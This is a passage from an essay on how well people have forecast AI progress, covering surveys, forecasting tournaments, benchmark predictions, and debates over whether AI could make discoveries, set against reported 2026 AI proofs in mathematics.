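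Forecasts of human-level AI are harder to grade because the event hasn't happened. Researchers' combined forecast moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, then jumped to 2047 in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the jump was a response to progress or another case of placing AI a couple of decades away. Survey format also affects the answers a great deal. In 2023, researchers asked to name the year with a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities by fixed years implied 34. But even 34 years was less than the combined answer of 37 in 2022, so format alone doesn't explain the jump.

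The forecast date can also change when different people answer. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that questioned some of the 2016 respondents again. Their date for human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the 2019 respondents as a whole expected many of the smaller milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016.

### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters, with their strong records, might have avoided these mistakes. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought 169 specialists and superforecasters together to answer 172 questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions with known answers. On AI, both groups expected too little:

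| What AI achieved | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four failures aren't independent, because all four results depended on the rapid improvement of language models in the same few years. Someone who underestimated that improvement would have been wrong about all of them.

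Specialists did better than superforecasters on AI but worse on green technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists were also more optimistic about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, predicting $3.50 a kilogram when the actual price was $7.50. The AI specialists' better scores may therefore partly reflect a tendency among specialists to be optimistic about their own field, which helped in AI because the field was moving fast. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

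Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The simple rules scored well partly because of the choice of questions. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and a rule that predicts more of the same will do well on both. The same rules would do badly in a tournament made up entirely of sudden advances. The result is a good reason to start from the trend, but forecasters can't use it to estimate how often trends break.

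### Forecasts for 2025 and after

A later survey tested forecasters who followed AI closely. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people, mostly early in their careers, half of whom expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 compare with the results like this:

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
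|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

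(New results from OpenAI's model o3 soon raised the starting values for SWE-Bench Verified to 71.7% and for FrontierMath to 24%, and the organisers updated the survey a few weeks after it opened.)

The forecasters predicted test scores well, except on Cybench, and predicted revenue and public opinion badly. Their written reasons suggest that some got Cybench wrong because they didn't extend the trend. Many did extend the revenue trend, but they assumed revenue would grow two- or threefold in the year, and it grew about 4.8-fold.

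LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel on AI, is too new to have much of a record. *Wave 2* (2025) reports the panel's answers from August and September 2025. The experts' median probability that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave a probability of 50% or more, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Those with high forecasts often cited AI's gold medals at the Olympiad. Those with low forecasts tended to reply that Olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques in an afternoon, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career.

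The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 14 months later. Under the strict wording, nobody can score the forecasts until the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts a solution. The median now looks too low as a forecast of what AI could do, though one outcome can't settle that. The experts who treated the Olympiad as a precursor were closer. For software, the panel's experts expected the record time horizon at 80% success to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that a model was already close to that in May.

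### Where trends have the advantage

Scored questions aren't a fair sample of all questions. In the tournament, 134 of the 172 questions were still unresolved, including most of the ones people care about. We also can't assume that people who do well on short-term questions will do well on long-term ones. Tournament forecasters' accuracy on the scored questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the risks this century. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as people who expected it later.

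Some forecasts are also much easier to get right than others. A run of successes with "no earlier than" dates, like Brooks's for driverless taxis, is weaker evidence of skill than a run with exact dates.

With those limits, the record supports using trends to forecast quantities that have been measured for years, up to about ten years ahead. In the energy study, trend models did better than specialists, and in the tournament nobody clearly beat a simple extrapolation. A specialist whose forecast departs from the trend should therefore have a specific reason, such as a new method or a cut in funding. Trend forecasts can still be too cautious, as they were for wind power and AI revenue, or far too optimistic, as they were for fusion, which none of these collections includes.

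There is much less evidence on forecasting the date of a new capability. None of these studies tests trend lines against specialists on tasks such as folding laundry or proving a theorem, where the forecaster must also guess the threshold. Specialists have predicted such dates poorly, but a trend doesn't supply the threshold. Sievert's method suggests that forecasters could take the rate of progress from measurements and ask specialists which parts of the task current systems still can't do.

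## The argument that AI had never made a discovery

Many people who doubted that AI would soon do original research pointed out that it had never done any. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why language models, which had memorised nearly all of human knowledge, hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel said that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice links between the known causes of a symptom and see a cure.

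Patel was asking for an explanation. A forecaster who wants to get a prediction out of the same facts needs five steps:

1. Language models hold most of recorded human knowledge.
2. A person who held that much knowledge would have made discoveries with it.
3. Language models have made none.
4. So they lack something that discovery requires.
5. So AI is not about to make discoveries.

### The replies at the time

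The economist Tyler Cowen rejected the third step. "I think they have, we just haven't asked them," he quipped in 2023. In effect, he was saying that the elicitation gap was hiding the discoveries. In *Dwarkesh's Question*, a February 2025 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he called that answer "less clear today" and added that, according to Patel, nobody had found a good one.

Cowen's answer got weaker as more people used the models. Suppose models could make discoveries, but only in response to one serious research question in 100,000. After 10,000 such questions, the chance of no discovery is still 90%. After a million, it is about 1 in 22,000. Tens of millions of people had used chatbots seriously by 2025, but most weren't asking research questions, and someone also has to recognise a discovery when it appears.

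In *LLM Daydreaming*, the essayist Gwern Branwen accepted that models had made no discoveries and suggested two things they might lack. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, don't change after training, so it can't build on its own results. Gwern knew of no one with this kind of amnesia who had produced major new ideas. This weakens the second step too, because it suggests comparing a model with a very well-read amnesiac instead of an ordinary person. Models also do nothing between questions, whereas people's minds wander, and they sometimes solve a problem while thinking about something else.

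Gwern thought a program for idle thought wouldn't be hard to write:

1. Pick two facts at random from a large store.
2. Ask a model to look for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. Ask another model to score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the best ideas to the store, so that later rounds can combine them with other facts.

A store of a million facts contains about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of which would yield nothing useful. Gwern roughly estimated that a model might spend up to 20 times as much computing on daydreaming as on ordinary work, and few customers would pay for that. So price, more than technical difficulty, may explain why no such system existed.

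Cowen and Gwern attacked different parts of the argument. Cowen thought that perhaps nothing was missing, while Gwern agreed that something was missing but thought the fifth step still didn't follow, because somebody could build what was missing.

Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, were more pessimistic. They divided science into an "easy problem", solving what scientists have specified in advance, and a "hard problem", coming up with the problem itself. They argued that the hard problem was beyond current algorithms because it requires people to keep revising their concepts under poorly defined constraints. AI could answer even very difficult questions that people have already asked without contradicting this claim.

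### What AI then proved

The first results came in 2025 and were narrow. In May, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and revise programs, found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969 required. People had chosen the problem and written the program that scored each attempt, so this was what Battleday and Gershman call the easy problem.

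Much larger results followed in 2026. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls it the first somewhat famous problem a language model had resolved.

On 8 September, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed can become infinite. The question was one of the six Millennium Prize Problems still open. *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model. *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports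 that the agents needed 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is about a century of work for a single agent.

People may have contributed more than direction. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, Awan (2026) points to the human research behind the proof and asks what should count as an AI discovery. The proof lets a smooth outside force act on the fluid. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett writes that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result.

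Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day. "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof," he wrote in a statement quoted in Dupré (2026), *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. He says he guided the approach until Claude, Anthropic's model, "far outpaced" him near the end. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, had shown colleagues a 900-page draft of a rival proof months earlier, and experts are still checking it.

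Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 about how hard certain sums are to compute. To calculate the determinant of a square grid of numbers, you take every way of choosing exactly one entry from each row and column, multiply the entries in each choice, and add or subtract the products according to a rule. The permanent is the same sum with every product added. The determinant has shortcuts that make the work grow only as a power of the grid's size. The new proofs establish that no combination of additions and multiplications gives such a shortcut for the permanent. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that computer scientists had long considered VP ≠ VNP a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in their field.

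Humans did less of the work in this case. Anthropic says that Claude discovered the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the argument into Lean, a language in which software can check every step, while its researchers helped improve the presentation. Faisal (2026) notes in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that no human mathematician had checked the proof when it came out.

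The same week, three computer scientists published the first deterministic method for finding a network's minimum spanning tree (the set of links that connects every point with the least total weight) in time proportional to the network's size. They credited the main ideas entirely to an OpenAI model, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and described their own work as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. Aaronson (2026), discussing another result from those days in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, remarks that using AI for such a proof would have seemed "strange and wonderful" as recently as 2025.

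### Where the argument failed

The third step is now false, at least for mathematics. Cowen's quip even came literally true when Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training, gave ChatGPT a 60-year-old problem. ChatGPT proved the conjecture by a method no human had thought of, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. That doesn't show that Cowen was right in 2023, since Price used a much later model.

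AI probably did lack something essential in 2023. Since then, developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning and learned to run thousands of agents on one problem. Neither is what Gwern proposed. OpenAI's agents spent enormous effort on attempts that mostly failed, as his daydreaming program would, but they worked on a question people had chosen instead of wandering between random facts. A critic can therefore be right that an ingredient is missing but wrong about which one, or about whether AI can succeed without it.

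The mistake was to infer that discovery was not near because something was missing. AI would have made no discoveries in 2023 whether the missing part was three years away or thirty, so the lack of discoveries could not help a forecaster choose between the two. To estimate a date, a forecaster needed to know how hard the missing part was to build and who was trying to build it.

People made the same mistake on a smaller scale during the summer of 2026. An Anthropic staff member asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the points where a certain function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on one line. Claude failed but improved a related result while trying, as Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes.

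Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". The number theorist James Maynard said that, even on a very optimistic view, there was "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis itself, according to TechSpot. The full proof came 102 days after Anthropic's announcement:

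| Date in 2026 | Best result about the zeros |
|---|---|
| Before August | At least 41.6% lie on the line |
| 10 August | At least 67.2% lie on the line |
| By 19 November | None is more than 3/8 away from the line |
| 20 November | All of them lie on the line |

Maynard was talking about particular methods, and he may well have been right about them. A method that reaches 67% may have no way of reaching 100%, so raising the percentage is weak evidence that a proof will follow. The improvement was much better evidence of what AI would be able to do in number theory. A forecaster needed to ask what a system that could do this in August might do by winter, with whatever methods it found.

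At a dinner on 19 November, someone asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years off. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recalls replying that nobody should be sure of such things any more, citing the result about 3/8. He woke the next morning to news of the proof.

Few forecasters had predicted that much. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050, and that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. One surprise doesn't make 10% a bad forecast, but this one followed several others in the same direction.

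### How far the mathematical results carry over

Proving a theorem is a single-success task, and a computer can check whether it has been done. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they certified 17 million lines of proof in about a day without anyone having to understand the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in a shared library. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent programs checked the reasoning.

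Patel's own example was a medical cure, which no program can check. Somebody has to give the treatment to patients and wait. If a system suggests a thousand cures and only one works, nobody can use the discovery until people find out which one it is. The proofs of 2026 are therefore much weaker evidence about medicine than about mathematics. Williams thinks the skill may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding.

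It is also unclear whether the Riemann proof contains what Patel asked for. In March, Tao had told him that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expected a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet say whether it has either.

Battleday and Gershman's claim has held up better than Patel's premise. People had posed nearly all of these problems, some more than a century ago. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that in August the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said Claude could do interesting research, "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it". Claude had moved from the problem it was given to one it could make progress on, but that problem was also old, and choosing it falls far short of inventing a new field.

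### Learning on the job

In June 2025, Patel again argued from a missing capability, this time in ordinary office work. New Savanna's *Dwarkesh's problems with LLMs* (2025) quotes his essay at length. He had probably spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to help with his podcast, on tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking clips to post. He rated them five out of ten, but his main complaint was that they never got better. An employee learns from feedback and mistakes, whereas a model might pick up his preferences halfway through a session but would lose them when the session ended.

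He concluded that AI was unlikely to transform the economy within the next few years, though he expected the models' value to jump suddenly once somebody solved the problem. The limitation he observed was real, and many users would have recognised it. As with discovery, though, the forecast depends on how hard the missing ability is to supply, and people disagree widely about that. According to New Savanna, it will take a new kind of hardware. One commenter at Understanding AI calls continual learning "almost trivial" technically, because a developer could keep adjusting the weights during use, but says that models learn too slowly for this to be worth the cost. Another suggests that taking notes and retraining the model from time to time may not be fundamentally different from what people do.

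AI agents already get around the problem partly by writing notes in files that they read at the start of the next session. Patel doubted in advance that this would work well outside programming, because a written summary loses too much of what a worker learns from experience. In a 2026 interview on his podcast, he was still asking Amodei whether continual learning was necessary.

The evidence from late 2026 is indirect. In METR's November tests, models kept improving on tasks that a computer can score but did badly on tasks that required judgment. We would expect this if models can't absorb experience, but it could also mean that developers have trained them less on tasks that require judgment.

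A useful precursor to AI employees would be an agent whose error rate falls over three months in one job, as a new employee's would, without its developer retraining it. A company with such an agent would have good reason to advertise it, and customers would notice the improvement, so the detection probability is high. If agents have been in offices for a year or two and still make the same mistakes in the twelfth week as in the first, that should count heavily against AI employees arriving soon afterwards. The absence of a complete AI employee today counts for less, because office work requires dependable performance, which would probably come some time after an agent first showed clear improvement on the job.

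### Are AI scientists close?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee combined the two arguments in the first half of 2026. Lee, in *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*, starts from an experiment. He gave ChatGPT nine paragraphs of an essay he had written in 2012 and never published, and it named him as the author but couldn't give a specific reason. Models evidently have implicit knowledge, meaning things they know and can't explain. Lee's argument is that they gain nearly all of it in training:

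1. Scientists form hunches as they work with new data, and original insights grow out of these hunches.
2. A model forms few new hunches after training.
3. When an agent's working memory fills up, only its written notes survive, and a hunch that nobody can put into words doesn't get into the notes.
4. So an agent built on today's models can't learn from experiments as a scientist does.

He compared such an agent to a job filled by a different temporary worker every Monday, each with only the previous workers' notes to go on. He conceded that agents might do better than this suggests because they read so fast and can go through so many rounds, but he suspected that people would have to do the "deep thinking" for "at least the next few years".

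Within months, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, which surely required deep thinking. If Lee's forecast covered all work that requires deep thinking, it failed. But his argument mainly concerns what scientists learn from experiments, and a proof needs no new observations, so the proofs don't refute it. His readers' objections address it more directly. One, who works with scientists, put deep insight at about 0.1% of the job and said that most of the rest is collecting data. Another replied that even repeating an experiment can depend on tricks nobody wrote down, so a laboratory sometimes has to fly someone in to demonstrate them. A third asked for a testable definition of an "automated AI scientist" that AI hadn't already met.

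That request matters for forecasting because, without a definition, an absence cannot count as evidence. One candidate for a precursor could be tested now with few resources. A model would read a large amount of work by an unknown author whose writing was not in its training data, and the test would be whether it then recognises a new piece as easily as it recognised Lee's. Lee expects the model to fail, but says he lacks the unpublished articles to run the test. Until somebody runs it, the lack of a success is not evidence for his view.

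A stronger precursor would be an agent that repeatedly finds patterns in new experimental results that human researchers had missed and later experiments confirm. AI research is the best place to look, because agents can run the experiments themselves on a computer. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If its agents have run many thousands of experiments by then and people are still supplying every important idea, that will be strong evidence that Lee was right about what is missing. The same outcome in biology would be weaker evidence, because a single experiment there can take months and an agent may need someone else to carry it out.
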